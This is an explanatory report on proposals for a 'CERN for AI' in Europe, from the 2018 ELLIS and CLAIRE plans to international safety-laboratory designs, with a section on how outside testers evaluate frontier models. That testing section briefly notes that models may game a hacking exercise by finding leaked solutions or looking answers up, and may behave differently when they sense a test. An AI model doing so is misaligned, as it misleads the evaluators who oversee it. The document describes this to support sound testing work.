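# Proposals for a CERN-style European AI research facility and what they could do for Europe's credibility on AI safety

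## What CERN is, and what testing a frontier model involves

"CERN for AI" refers to a proposed public institution that would pool resources for artificial intelligence research. It is named after CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, a particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. European researchers, think tanks and politicians have proposed versions of it since 2018. In Paris on 2 December 2026, seven EU states launched a related project, a non-profit laboratory called the European Future AI Initiative, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*.

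The case for pooling resources starts from Europe's dependence on foreign AI models. American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers, all of which belong to American or Chinese companies, although one, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. At the Paris launch, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen complained that the United States and China had spent the past year restricting access to leading technologies, according to the news agency report in Income Magazine's *Opt giganți industriali europeni s-au angajat la Paris în proiecte*.

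A European government that cannot run its own tests must rely on the developer's word or another country's tests to learn whether a frontier AI model could help someone attack a power grid. Could a shared laboratory give Europe the ability to run such tests, and would other governments and AI companies take its judgement seriously? Most people who have called for a CERN for AI had other goals, usually competitiveness or scientific strength, so it helps to know what CERN is and what testing AI models involves.

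### CERN as an institution

CERN was established by a treaty that twelve states approved and opened for signature in Paris on 1 July 1953, and that entered into force on 29 September 1954. The treaty text on Overheid.nl, a Dutch government site, lists the states as Belgium, Denmark, France, West Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia. According to CERN's slides on its governance, the founders wanted to pool resources for first-rate research facilities, stop the drain of scientists from Europe and restore peaceful collaboration.

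Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), every member state must contribute to both construction and running costs. Each state's share is based on its average net national income over the three latest years for which statistics exist. The Council, CERN's governing body, resets the scale every three years by a two-thirds majority and can reduce the contributions of poorer members. The Council also votes on the budget, so the treaty doesn't fix the total amount that members pay. A state that falls about two years behind on its payments normally loses its vote. A state that gives notice of withdrawal remains a member until the end of the following financial year. Much of CERN's financial stability comes from these rules, because they slow down governments that want to cut their contributions.

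Each state has one vote in the Council, whatever it pays, and sends up to two delegates. CERN's *Our Governance* describes one as representing the government and the other as representing national scientific interests. This division is a custom that neither the convention nor CERN's *Council rules of procedure* requires. Most decisions need a simple majority, though the Council tries to get close to unanimity. The Council appoints a Director-General to run the laboratory, and neither the Director-General nor the staff may take instructions from any government.

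Most of the people who do science at CERN do not work for it. CERN (2017) counted about 3,200 people it employed that year and about 13,000 associated scientists, engineers and technicians who belonged to a home institution and used CERN's equipment. They come to Geneva to build or run experiments, then return to their home institutions.

Under Article II of its convention, CERN is to have "no concern with work for military requirements", and its results must be "published or otherwise made generally available". This clause was in the original text, which the UK foreign ministry keeps in its treaty series (FCDO, 1960). However, no member state has to hand over information if it thinks that doing so would harm its own security.

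In February 2026 Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens tried to pin down what had made this arrangement work. They are chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, a research network that has campaigned for a CERN for AI since 2018. Writing for the news service Science Business, they credited CERN's success to six attributes:

1. An international treaty created it, which gives it political legitimacy and financial stability.
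2. No company, single nation or single organisation (they name the Commission) controls it, and only public money pays for it.
3. Each member state sends a scientific and a political delegate to its governing body.
4. Its funding is substantial, stable and long-term, because the treaty binds the states that pay.
5. It concentrates talent, money and equipment in one place.
6. It lifts all its members, since scientists come from across Europe for a time and take home what they have learned.

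Hoos and Irgens wrote as advocates, and in the same article they accused the Commission of misusing the CERN name for its own programmes. Their list of six attributes mostly agrees with CERN's legal texts but simplifies them. The convention lets a Director-General accept gifts if no condition attached to them conflicts with CERN's purposes, so the exclusively public funding in the second attribute is a choice, not a rule. The fourth attribute is accurate about the duty to contribute but less so about the amount. CERN had all six attributes at once, so its history cannot show which of them a laboratory could do without. Anyone can still use the list to check a plan that claims the CERN name.

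None of the six involves judging other people's work. CERN studies particle collisions that it makes in its own machines, but a body that tests frontier models must first ask somebody else for the model it wants to study.

### How an outside tester examines a model

Testing a frontier model means examining it hands-on for dangerous capabilities and behaviour its developer did not intend, and checking how strong its safeguards are. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, before it took that name in February 2025, describes one such exercise. The tester hides a "flag", such as a short string of text, in a computer system and sets the model the task of finding it, which requires discovering and exploiting a weakness in the system. The exercise stands in for a real break-in, and software can mark it because the model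 either produces the flag or doesn't.

A tester first needs access to the model, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets it and in what form. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, the tester can send the model requests and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some information about the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to each possible next word, or permission to train it further on the tester's own data. White-box access gives the tester full access to the model's internal workings.

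For the flag exercise, the version of the model matters as much as the depth of access. The public version may refuse to attack a computer, which leaves the tester not knowing whether it could. Testers therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to decline harmful requests, and for permission to switch off the filters around it. Developers have reason to hesitate, because a dishonest tester could use the unrestricted version for a real attack, and the word probabilities can reveal details of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues think technical and legal precautions from other industries can probably contain these risks.

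Time is often the tighter constraint. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a voluntary tool that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. The UK institute estimated that even its lightest, fully automated round of tests would take one to two weeks from start to finished report, and that the tests alone would take several weeks in its deepest round. Testers also lose some of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists very low limits on how many requests they may send, model updates during a test that invalidate earlier results, and providers that switch to a weaker model without notice when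 their servers are overloaded.

The tester then tries to draw out everything the model can do, a step called capability elicitation. Simply telling the model to find the flag would probably understate its ability, so the tester gives it a command line, prompts it to break the problem into parts, and builds a "scaffold", a surrounding program that feeds each result back to the model so that it can try something else. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. A patient criminal would use the same techniques, so a tester who skips this step underestimates the risk.

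However, a tester who polishes the instructions on the same tasks that later go into the report will overstate what the model can do on new ones. To avoid this, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests splitting the tasks: two to five for free experiment, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent that nobody looks at until the final run. The network's ten members include the EU and France. The guide leaves tests of AI agents, such as the flag exercise, to other documents, but notes that its practices also apply to many such tests.

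Testers repeat the final run many times because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next. If the model finds the flag in 3 runs out of 10, the observed success rate is 30 per cent, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 11 to 60 per cent, which is too wide to tell a poor attacker from a competent one. With 30 successes in 100 runs, the interval narrows to roughly 22 to 40 per cent. At a 30 per cent success rate, an attacker who can make five independent attempts and needs only one to work succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. The 30 and 83 per cent figures describe the same model, so a report that gives either one without the counting rule is close to useless. The network's guide therefore recommends that testers document the rule and publish their uncertainty along with the score.

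Testers read the transcripts, with software to help when there are too many, because scores can mislead even over many runs. A model may reach the flag by finding a solution file that someone left in the test environment, or by looking up the answer online. It may also behave differently when something in the task suggests a test. The transcripts also serve the second purpose of frontier testing, which is to find unintended behaviour. If the model attacked a machine outside the exercise, that would be unintended behaviour whether or not it found the flag.

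The tests described so far are run with the safeguards off. To judge the safeguards, the tester turns them back on and asks specialists to try to get the forbidden help anyway. If the unrestricted model finds the flag easily and the specialists cannot get the protected one to help, public safety depends on the safeguards continuing to work. If the specialists succeed in an afternoon, the safeguards offer little protection. Either result is useful only if the report identifies which version produced each score. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer who reports only results with safeguards applied can make a system look less dangerous than it would be if somebody bypassed them.

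A test report should explain what the test was for and whom it imitated, such as a curious novice or a skilled criminal, as the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, the same piece favours openness about methods but not about sensitive details, such as successful tricks for getting past safeguards. A testing body cannot follow CERN's publication rule to the letter, because a full account of a working attack would help potential attackers. Some findings go to the developer instead. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the AI Security Institute's results feed into stronger safeguards in partnership with the companies.

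Even a careful report supports only limited claims. The UK institute judged the science too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe. Capturing the flag in the exercise proves that the model can do it, but a failure proves only that this tester could not get the model to do it in the time available.

### Credibility, and what a laboratory would be for

Safety credibility is the readiness of other governments and AI developers to rely on a body's findings about AI risk. It is different from legal authority. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including by requesting information and access to models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). This power can give European officials access to a model, but it cannot make the US government or a developer in California trust their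 findings.

Independence is the most commonly cited condition for credible testing. A growing literature, which *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* reviews, holds that test evidence is credible only if outsiders can scrutinise models independently of developers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the companies' industry body, describes the purpose of outside assessment more mildly, as a way to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement expertise. Charnock and colleagues argue that depth of access matters too, because a tester who sees more can verify more. Their argument is plausible, but they base it on earlier literature, published evaluation reports and expert discussions, not on evidence of what governments have relied on.

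*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes outside testing as dependent on the goodwill of a few companies. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with employee-like privileges in their laboratories, and disputes over publishing the findings followed almost at once. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little agreement on the scope of outside assessments or on how to disclose the results. Companies that can choose their testers will tend to admit those they already trust, and testers earn that trust by doing such tests. To gain access, a new European body would need either legal authority or skills that the companies want.

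Whether a CERN for AI could manage this depends on the job its founders give it, which might be building frontier models, researching how to make AI safe, or testing models that other people have built. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes a "CERN for Frontier AI", which would train such models, from a "CERN for AI Safety", which would study how to understand and control them, and adds a third version for public goods such as medical research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) likewise distinguishes a body that would develop frontier AI from a safety research project, which would have large computing resources and access to models by agreement with their developers. A testing body would also need access to models, but it would produce judgements on particular models and would have to deliver them while the developers could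 still act on them.

CERN is a good template for a laboratory that trains its own models and a fair one for testing. Such a laboratory needs the large, long-term public funding in one place that the six attributes describe, and it can examine its own work without anyone's permission. Safety research can also follow CERN's practice of publishing results. Testing needs far less computing than training, but it requires a good deal of secrecy and sometimes information from security services. The UK institute counts access to such information among the advantages of a state-backed tester. Copying Article II of CERN's convention word for word would therefore make testing harder.

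Combining the jobs also has a drawback. According to the UK institute, outside testers draw much of their legitimacy from having no conflict of interest. A European laboratory that trained its own frontier model would gain staff with direct experience of building such models, but it would compete with the companies whose models it was asking to see.

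## 2018 to 2023: researchers call for a shared European AI laboratory

Gary Marcus made one of the earliest calls for a CERN for AI in the *New York Times* in July 2017, though his concern was not safety. Marcus was a professor of psychology and neural science at New York University and had founded an AI start-up that Uber bought. Picciano reproduced the core of his argument in the blog post *Gary Marx*, which gets Marcus's name wrong. Marcus argued that university laboratories were too small for problems like machine reading, in which a system has to parse sentences, represent the knowledge in them and infer what the writer left out. Each of those steps, he thought, could occupy one laboratory for a lifetime. Companies had the resources but tended to use them on narrow problems, such as placing advertisements. He envied the physicists at CERN, who had thousands of colleagues and billions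 in funding and shared their results with the world. OpenAI, which then had about 50 staff, seemed tiny to him by comparison.

Picciano doubted that large companies would give up their own interest in AI or trust one another enough to collaborate. He expected one or more of them to make the major breakthroughs alone within ten to fifteen years, a forecast that has held up well. Marcus (2023), in *Controlling AI*, recalled that his proposal had met "relatively little response". In *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance of AI* (2023), he explained that in 2017 he had been concerned with AI for medicine, not AI safety as such. His CERN for AI was to be a laboratory for problems too complex for a university and not profitable enough for a company. By 2023 he wanted one for AI safety, and several other proposals that year called for the same.

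The idea soon gained more organised support in Europe. In January 2018 Philipp Slusallek, a scientific director at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), wrote a piece for the OECD Forum asking whether the world needed a CERN for AI. Twenty-five European countries signed a declaration of cooperation on AI on 10 April that year, and the European Commission published its AI strategy on 25 April. In her survey of EU AI policy, Stix (2021) notes that the declaration was not binding. She puts the Commission's planned spending on AI research and innovation for 2018 to 2020 at €1.5 billion, 70 per cent more than before.

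### Two designs in 2018

On 24 April 2018, the day before the Commission's strategy came out, a group of scientists called for a European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, or ELLIS. The 20 signatories reported in TechHQ's *Scientists call for establishment of European AI lab* worked in machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from data. They argued in the ELLIS open letter (2018) that Europe was "not keeping up". They wrote that many of the best laboratories and places to do a doctorate were in North America, and that basic research was moving into companies that paid better than universities. Most of the companies doing top work, they added, had American or Chinese owners, and American firms were continuously trying to recruit virtually all the leading people in Europe's few remaining centres of excellence.

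The signatories wrote that funding for AI was plentiful but outstanding researchers were extremely hard to attract, so they designed ELLIS around jobs. It would offer permanent posts, with a career path from the equivalent of assistant professor to full professor, and researchers could divide their time between ELLIS and a university or company. Anyone who founded a start-up in a partner country based on work done at ELLIS would give up only a modest share of the company. Peers from other countries would choose the fellows, to keep political pressure at home from influencing appointments.

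ELLIS would be an intergovernmental organisation like the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, which has sites in several countries. Each site would be at least as large as a major institute of Germany's Max Planck Society. It would have about €100 million for infrastructure and an annual budget rising to €30 million over ten years, so it would cost less than €400 million in its first decade. The host country would pay for the site and its running costs, including housing and childcare for visitors, and the organisers would seek fellowship money from the EU, governments, foundations and industry.

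The letter's stated aims are the best basic research and economic benefit for Europe. It does not contain the words "safety" or "testing", and its closest reference to safety is a hope, expressed at the end, that European values will help shape the technology's impact.

CLAIRE, the network that later became CAIRNE, followed on 18 June 2018 with a vision document that carried 600 signatures, according to CLAIRE's *About*. Holger Hoos, Morten Irgens and Slusallek wrote it and acknowledged the ELLIS letter as an inspiration. By the autumn more than 2,000 people had endorsed the initiative, over 1,100 of them AI experts, according to DFKI's *Scientists from all across Europe meet to strengthen Europe's global position*. CLAIRE and ELLIS shared some supporters. In *A European Vision for AI*, Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek listed 164 key supporters that September, including Jürgen Schmidhuber, who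 helped found the ELLIS society three months later, and Nuria Oliver, who later joined the ELLIS board.

The ELLIS signatories and CLAIRE's founders disagreed about how much of AI the new body should cover. The ELLIS signatories wanted it to focus on machine learning, which they considered the best chance of approaching human-level general intelligence. CLAIRE wanted it to cover all of AI, including planning, robotics and automated reasoning, in which software draws logical conclusions step by step. CLAIRE's founders argued in their *FAQ* that automated reasoning had already helped engineers build extremely complex hardware and software without bugs. They expected that combining it with machine learning would provide the basis for "reliable, trustworthy, safe AI".

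CLAIRE's design included a central facility, which ELLIS's lacked. Existing and new laboratories would form a network, with some acting as regional centres of excellence, and a new facility called the CLAIRE Hub would bring their researchers together. In a summary of its plans, CLAIRE said the hub would have a "Google-scale" data and computer centre, robotics laboratories and a shared store of datasets. DFKI described these as resources that would otherwise be out of reach. The hub would have support staff but no permanent scientists, because a permanent faculty would drain talent from the laboratories the hub was meant to help. Researchers would instead visit to work on joint projects, much as they do at CERN. Hoos later spoke of hosting up to 800 researchers at a time.

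The founders acknowledged that their plan differed from CERN. They wanted much closer links with industry, and they thought AI researchers depended less than physicists on a single experimental facility. They also wanted fame like CERN's, and hoped that a shared "trademark" for European AI research would win attention for laboratories that few people outside the field had heard of.

CLAIRE asked for far more money than ELLIS did. It wanted the EU, national governments and industry to fund it for at least ten years, with a budget about ten times that of a FET Flagship, the EU's largest kind of research project at the time. It described this budget as roughly comparable to CERN's. Hoos and colleagues deliberately left the details of organisation and financing for later.

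They also went further on safety than the ELLIS signatories by calling for an "AI manifesto" modelled on the Russell-Einstein manifesto of 1955, in which leading scientists warned about nuclear weapons. It would set limits for the responsible use of AI, anticipate the consequences of deploying both specialised systems and "general, human-level AI", and explain how to check, using both measurement and judgement, that AI systems stayed within the limits. This amounted to a call for a science of testing, at a time when few politicians were interested in one. They thought European researchers were ideally placed to help lead a global effort on these questions, and their research agenda included value alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want.

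But they did not make anyone responsible for assessment. The hub's "test facilities" were for researchers to try out their own machines, in applications such as autonomous transport and advanced agriculture. The vision document does not discuss examining companies' models or obtaining pre-release access, meaning permission to test a model before the public can use it.

The ELLIS and CLAIRE designs each had something the other lacked, and a European body for testing frontier models would have needed both. ELLIS would have recruited the people who best understood learned models, which include today's frontier models. CLAIRE would have had a central institution with its own computers and a stated interest in measuring whether AI systems stayed within limits.

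### One lighthouse, two readings

The Commission seemed to side with CLAIRE in February 2020. In a white paper of 19 February, it proposed a "lighthouse" centre to coordinate European research and become a world reference of excellence, as Research Professional News reported in *EU plans lighthouse AI research centre and industry partnership* (2020). It warned against keeping a fragmented landscape of research centres, none large enough to compete with the leading institutes elsewhere. According to the Commission's figures, Europe invested €3.2 billion in AI research and innovation in 2016, compared with €6.5 billion in Asia and €12.1 billion in North America.

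In a statement carried by idw, a German science news service, Slusallek welcomed the lighthouse as the CERN-inspired hub that CLAIRE had wanted since 2018. According to AIhub's *CLAIRE endorses EU plan for AI and makes 10 key recommendations* (2020), CLAIRE largely endorsed the white paper in its June 2020 response to the public consultation, but Hoos wanted more detail on issues such as how to balance support for centres of excellence and the wider network.

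ELLIS used the word "lighthouse" differently. Its *Ambitious multi-centric European AI lighthouse moving forward* describes the lighthouse as a distributed set of strong centres and a single site as a mistake. ELLIS mainly argued that AI research, unlike particle physics, does not need unique and expensive machines in one place. It also argued that AI spreads through an economy through local ties between researchers and firms, which a remote centre would weaken. It predicted that a central site would absorb much of the EU's future funding without attracting the talent, so researchers at Europe's best existing centres might move overseas.

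The argument about machines is only partly convincing. Frontier AI came to need enormous computing centres, and by 2023 Hoos and Irgens were attributing the American breakthroughs to "sheer scale". But researchers can use a computer from another country more easily than they can build and maintain a particle detector from there. The case for a single site therefore depends mostly on the value of bringing people together in person. Hoos argued in Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’* (2020) that keeping up with a company like Google can depend on getting "the right people together".

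Neither camp considered the advantage of a single site for testing models. A developer that agreed to share an unrestricted version of its model would probably prefer to send it to one secure building rather than to thirty university departments.

The Commission settled on networks of existing centres. Its *European Network of AI Excellence Centres*, a call for research proposals under the EU's 2021 programme, describes each "pillar" of the lighthouse as a network that specialises in one topic and acts as a "virtual" centre of excellence. The Commission sought a network on safe and secure AI, along with methods of evaluating the resilience of AI systems and standard ways to measure their robustness. Applicants also had to contribute to good practice, standards and certification.

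This came closer to paying for safety testing than any other European plan of these years, and it was useful groundwork. It focused on safety by design, which means helping engineers build sound systems. A network could pass on up to a fifth of its EU money to outside groups, in grants of no more than €60,000 each. A grant that size can support a doctoral student or a small experiment, but hardly a team that examines frontier models within weeks of a release.

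Meanwhile both organisations grew. ELLIS's founders set up a society in Montreal in December 2018. According to a timeline from ELLIS (2021), the network went from 17 research units to 30 by September 2020, won EU funding for a network called ELISE and started a joint doctoral programme. It later reached 34 units in 14 countries, which had committed more than €300 million of their own money over five years, and announced a private endowment and public funds for the first ELLIS institute. The institute was a gain, but the units were mostly groups of researchers who already had jobs at strong universities.

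CLAIRE opened its headquarters in The Hague and seven more offices, in Saarbrücken, Prague, Rome, Oslo, Brussels, Zürich and Paris. Its research network grew to more than 400 groups and institutes with about 24,000 employees in 37 countries. The offices do administrative work, and nobody built the hub. CLAIRE describes its role as representing its members, promoting European AI and helping members collaborate on EU-funded projects.

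### Why no government paid for a hub

Few people disputed the need to pool resources. The Carnegie Endowment (2020), an American think tank, advised EU member states to acknowledge that they could not afford to keep up with AI by "going it alone". Nine European governments sent CLAIRE official letters of support, but neither the letters nor the advice led to a budget.

One obstacle was deciding where to put the hub. Times Higher Education reported in 2020 that member states might fear a central hub would undercut their own national AI strategies. Some were already funding alternatives. Germany's strategy, for example, included a Franco-German research network, which the European Commission's *Germany AI Strategy Report* describes as a "virtual centre". CLAIRE proposed making every stay at the hub temporary and attaching large research grants, so that no country would lose its professors for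 good. But one country would still get the building, the computers and the support jobs while the others helped to pay. When the Commission's scientific advisers later backed a CERN for AI, a Commission source told Science Business that states would find it hard to agree on a central location because AI was so sensitive.

The scientists' disagreement must have made it easier for governments not to act. A minister who asked researchers what they wanted would have heard two answers, and the networks were cheaper and gave something to almost every country. CLAIRE had also given governments little to sign. It had a vision and a rough total budget but had left the financing until later, while CERN's founding states had a convention with voting rules and a formula for contributions.

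In an article for Science Business in autumn 2023, Hoos and Irgens blamed the Commission, arguing that its strategy in effect returned money to the member states through "a plethora of modest investments", with little coordination with national programmes. They proposed concentrating resources on clear goals, as American companies had done. Their complaint fits the design of the networks, but even with a more concentrated budget, the Commission would still have needed member states to accept a location.

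All these explanations come from campaigners, reporters and an unnamed official. The record includes no account from the finance ministries that would have had to pay, so it is unclear whether location, cost or lack of interest mattered most.

### The €100 billion moonshot

The arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 changed the scale of what CLAIRE asked for. On 7 November 2023, CLAIRE published a three-page proposal, *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence*, with euRobotics, an association of about 250 robotics companies and research institutions. The proposal names no individual authors, and ELLIS is not among its sponsors.

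Kristian Kersting, a computer scientist in Darmstadt, had already used the word "moonshot" in 2021, in *To the moon and back again*, to describe a CERN for AI that would look for the fundamental laws of intelligent behaviour. CLAIRE and euRobotics wanted their moonshot to give European citizens, industries and public bodies "trustworthy European alternatives" to others' generative AI systems by the end of the decade. They feared lasting economic dependence on a few large foreign companies, and they worried especially about healthcare, education and law enforcement, where they thought European values differed markedly from American and Chinese ones.

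They estimated the public cost at roughly €100 billion between 2024 and 2029, or about €16.7 billion a year, and offered four comparisons:

- about 10 per cent of the EU's budget
- 12 times CERN's budget
- 73 per cent of NASA's budget
- an inflation-adjusted €240 billion for the whole Apollo programme, against €100 billion for the moonshot

The moonshot looks modest next to Apollo, but the Americans spread Apollo's cost over more than a decade, so yearly spending on the two would have been fairly close. In 2018 CLAIRE had asked for funding on roughly CERN's scale, and five years later it wanted twelve times CERN's budget. The yearly sum was also more than five times the Commission's estimate of all European investment in AI research and innovation in 2016. A proposal of that size needed a detailed budget, but its three pages contain no breakdown of the €100 billion.

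EU member states and associated countries, including the UK, would fund the project. The two associations also wanted to invite Canada, Japan and "possibly the United States", although the project was meant to free Europe from dependence on American technology. The plan centred on "a CERN for AI", a hub with large-scale computing, curated data and experimentation facilities, linked to a network of competence centres across the continent. Researchers would come for a fixed time and return home, as in the 2018 plan. The document does not specify a site, legal form or formula for sharing the cost, the points on which the earlier hub had stalled.

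The authors' precedents were CERN, the European Space Agency and Airbus, three cases in which European countries had joined forces to catch up with the United States. The moonshot borrowed the name and the use of visiting scientists from CERN, which sells nothing, but its goal was closer to that of Airbus, which competes with Boeing to sell aircraft.

The moonshot document gives safety more attention than the ELLIS letter does. Its subtitle includes the phrase "Safe Physical Interaction with the Real World", and it describes the challenge of "badly made or malevolent AI" as too important to leave to commercial interests. It defines "trustworthy" by the EU's seven criteria from 2019, which range from human oversight and technical robustness to environmental well-being. All of this applied to systems that Europe would build for itself, and the planned "testing facilities" were part of the infrastructure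 for building them. The document does not mention dangerous capabilities, independent evaluation or pre-release access to other developers' models.

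## 2023 to 2025: proposals for an international AI safety laboratory

In the year that CLAIRE asked for a €100 billion European project, AI governance researchers were using the CERN comparison to call for an international laboratory that would work out how to make advanced AI safe. Most of them worked in Britain and North America, several at AI companies.

Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind set out the design in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* with ten co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher in Montreal, and Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI. They cited two earlier calls for something similar: an interview with Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, and a Politico article in which Samuel Hammond argued for a Manhattan Project for AI safety.

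"International Institutions for Advanced AI" (2023) listed tasks that governments might need to handle together and grouped them into four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, as the UN's climate panel does on climate change. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards and perhaps check that countries followed them, while a Frontier AI Collaborative would give more countries access to the best systems. Only the AI Safety Project was modeled on CERN, along with ITER, the international fusion reactor project.

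### The AI Safety Project

The project would have large computing capacity, its own engineers and access to advanced models through agreements with the leading developers. It would recruit top researchers in AI, AI safety and related fields to study how to build and release systems that are reliable and harder to misuse. Ho and colleagues included work on measuring reliability and dangerous capabilities, on training methods that reduce risky behaviour, and on precautions after release, such as monitoring and accident response.

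The project was meant to speed up safety research by increasing its scale, resources and coordination. Ho and colleagues expected its international standing and equipment to attract researchers who would otherwise work on something else. They added in a footnote that safety may be underfunded because it is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they help pay for it. A shared institution would let companies and governments contribute together.

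The proposal did not copy CERN closely. The project did not have to be an intergovernmental body, so that it could draw on the expertise of companies and civil society. Because perceptions of AI risk varied around the world, "risk-conscious" actors would probably lead it, such as the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups. The EU was not among the examples. In the long run, membership would need to broaden so that other countries would recognise the research and use it. The project would publish its safety findings, while members could jointly own other inventions or license them cheaply, an arrangement for which the proposal cited CERN.

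The design gives the project the skills of a testing body but not the authority. Its researchers would develop tests for dangerous capabilities, but audits, certificates and licences count as monitoring, which Ho and colleagues assigned to the Governance Organization. When they rated whether each task would help to ensure safe development and use, they gave setting standards and building consensus a "yes" but safety research only a "maybe". A European government that wanted others to rely on its findings about a model would need a body that both developed tests and did the monitoring.

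The Frontier AI Collaborative would instead buy, fund or develop cutting-edge systems and distribute them, much as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, negotiates bulk contracts for vaccines. Ho and colleagues intended it for countries that companies served badly, for example because the companies' systems worked poorly in local languages or cost too much. More speculatively, they suggested offering membership to countries that accepted stricter regulation or limits on military AI. A neutral coalition with powerful models of its own might also calm an AI race, because falling behind would matter less. Its experts would get a head start in studying threats that other developers' systems were likely to pose.

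The Collaborative has to distribute powerful technology to do its job, which is risky because a model that can defend a power grid can probably also help attack one. The AI Safety Project avoids most of this risk but depends on others' models. Ho and colleagues noted that a Collaborative would probably do safety research anyway and, with extra resources, could become a world-leading Safety Project.

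### Three laboratories with one name

In February 2024 Girish Sastry of OpenAI, Lennart Heim and 17 co-authors compared frontier AI to CERN in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Four of them, including Bengio and Brundage, had also worked with Ho. They argued that frontier AI was becoming as expensive as CERN, ITER and the International Space Station, which all needed equipment that no university and not every country could afford. Countries could therefore share a large computing cluster and possibly the factories that make the next generation of chips.

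They distinguished three uses for such a cluster and gave the most arguments for a "CERN for Frontier AI":

- A private company that makes decisions affecting all of humanity has a legitimacy problem. An international project has less of one, especially if its members are democratically accountable and come from every region.
- If each additional frontier developer creates large upfront safety and security risks, it may be easier to make one shared project safe than many separate ones.
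- Members who were worried about the next stage of development could call a temporary halt.

Sastry and colleagues qualified the second argument in a footnote, acknowledging that several teams trying different approaches to safety might innovate faster and share some of what they learned.

The "CERN for AI for Good" would work on problems such as clean energy, and the "CERN for AI Safety" would work on understanding and controlling AI systems. The argument for both is that publicly funded projects have different incentives from companies. Sastry and colleagues hoped that such projects could also change the market by pushing private developers to compete on more than one dimension.

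Most of their reasoning supports a laboratory that trains frontier models. They suggested, for instance, that rival countries could build trust by raising their investments step by step, each in response to the others. The more a country had put into the shared project, the less likely it was to be hiding another of similar size. This makes sense for a project that trains frontier models, but a contribution to a safety laboratory would show little about what the country was training elsewhere. The cost argument is also weaker for a safety laboratory, because its computing would cost less.

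The frontier version carries the greater danger. Sastry and colleagues warned that it could be one of the most radical expansions of international organisations' power in history, and that an oppressive government might end up controlling the technology. They saw no widespread agreement on how to govern such a body. They presented the proposal as an illustration and disagreed among themselves about which of the paper's ideas were desirable.

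Other writers use the label without these distinctions. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a single facility for all frontier training runs. A separate monitoring agency would supervise the sharing of its models, and only countries that made verifiable commitments to safe computing practices could accumulate large amounts of computing power. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* argues for merging frontier AI efforts into one highly secure and transparent project. Frazier's *Prioritizing International AI Research* is closer to frontier testing. It describes a CERN for AI as a place where experts study the capabilities of advanced systems together, and concludes that an international body would do research on AI risk better than a national one.

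Elliot Jones gave the fullest account of what a laboratory for safety research would need, in an essay for *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024), a collection published by the London policy institute Chatham House. The laboratory would need its own data centres and staff who could manage relations with companies and governments. To study frontier models, it would also need privileged access to the models, their training data and other records of their design. In return, it could provide things that companies have little reason to supply, such as shared benchmarks and auditing tools. Jones added that its researchers could compare the safety of models from several developers, an advantage that no single company has.

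### RAND's business test

By 2025, "CERN for AI" referred to so many plans that RAND, an American research organisation, published a paper on what it might mean. *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) reviews CERN's history and sorts the overlapping and competing descriptions into five concepts, each covering different aspects of what other scholars had proposed. It proposes using Porter's five forces, a business strategy framework, to assess which concepts might deliver the greatest value and to understand the difficulties of coordinating and implementing them.

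Michael Porter of Harvard Business School devised the five forces as a checklist for working out how profitable an industry can be. The forces are existing rivals, possible newcomers, substitutes for the product, and the bargaining power of suppliers and of customers. If any of them is strong, someone else captures much of the value. A public laboratory isn't run for profit, so value has to mean something like usefulness to the countries that pay for it.

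It is easy to try the checklist on Ho's AI Safety Project:

- **Suppliers** have a great deal of power. A handful of developers own the models that the project needs, and any of them can refuse to share. Jones noted that specialised chips were in short supply too.
- **Customers** include the governments that pay for the project and the developers that might adopt its findings. The developers would thus be customers and suppliers at once, which strengthens their hand.
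- **Substitutes** already exist in the companies' own safety teams and in national testing institutes.
- **Newcomers** face a fairly low barrier, since another country can set up a testing team for much less than the price of a frontier model.
- **Rivals** would compete for researchers more than for money. Ho and colleagues described safety talent as very scarce.

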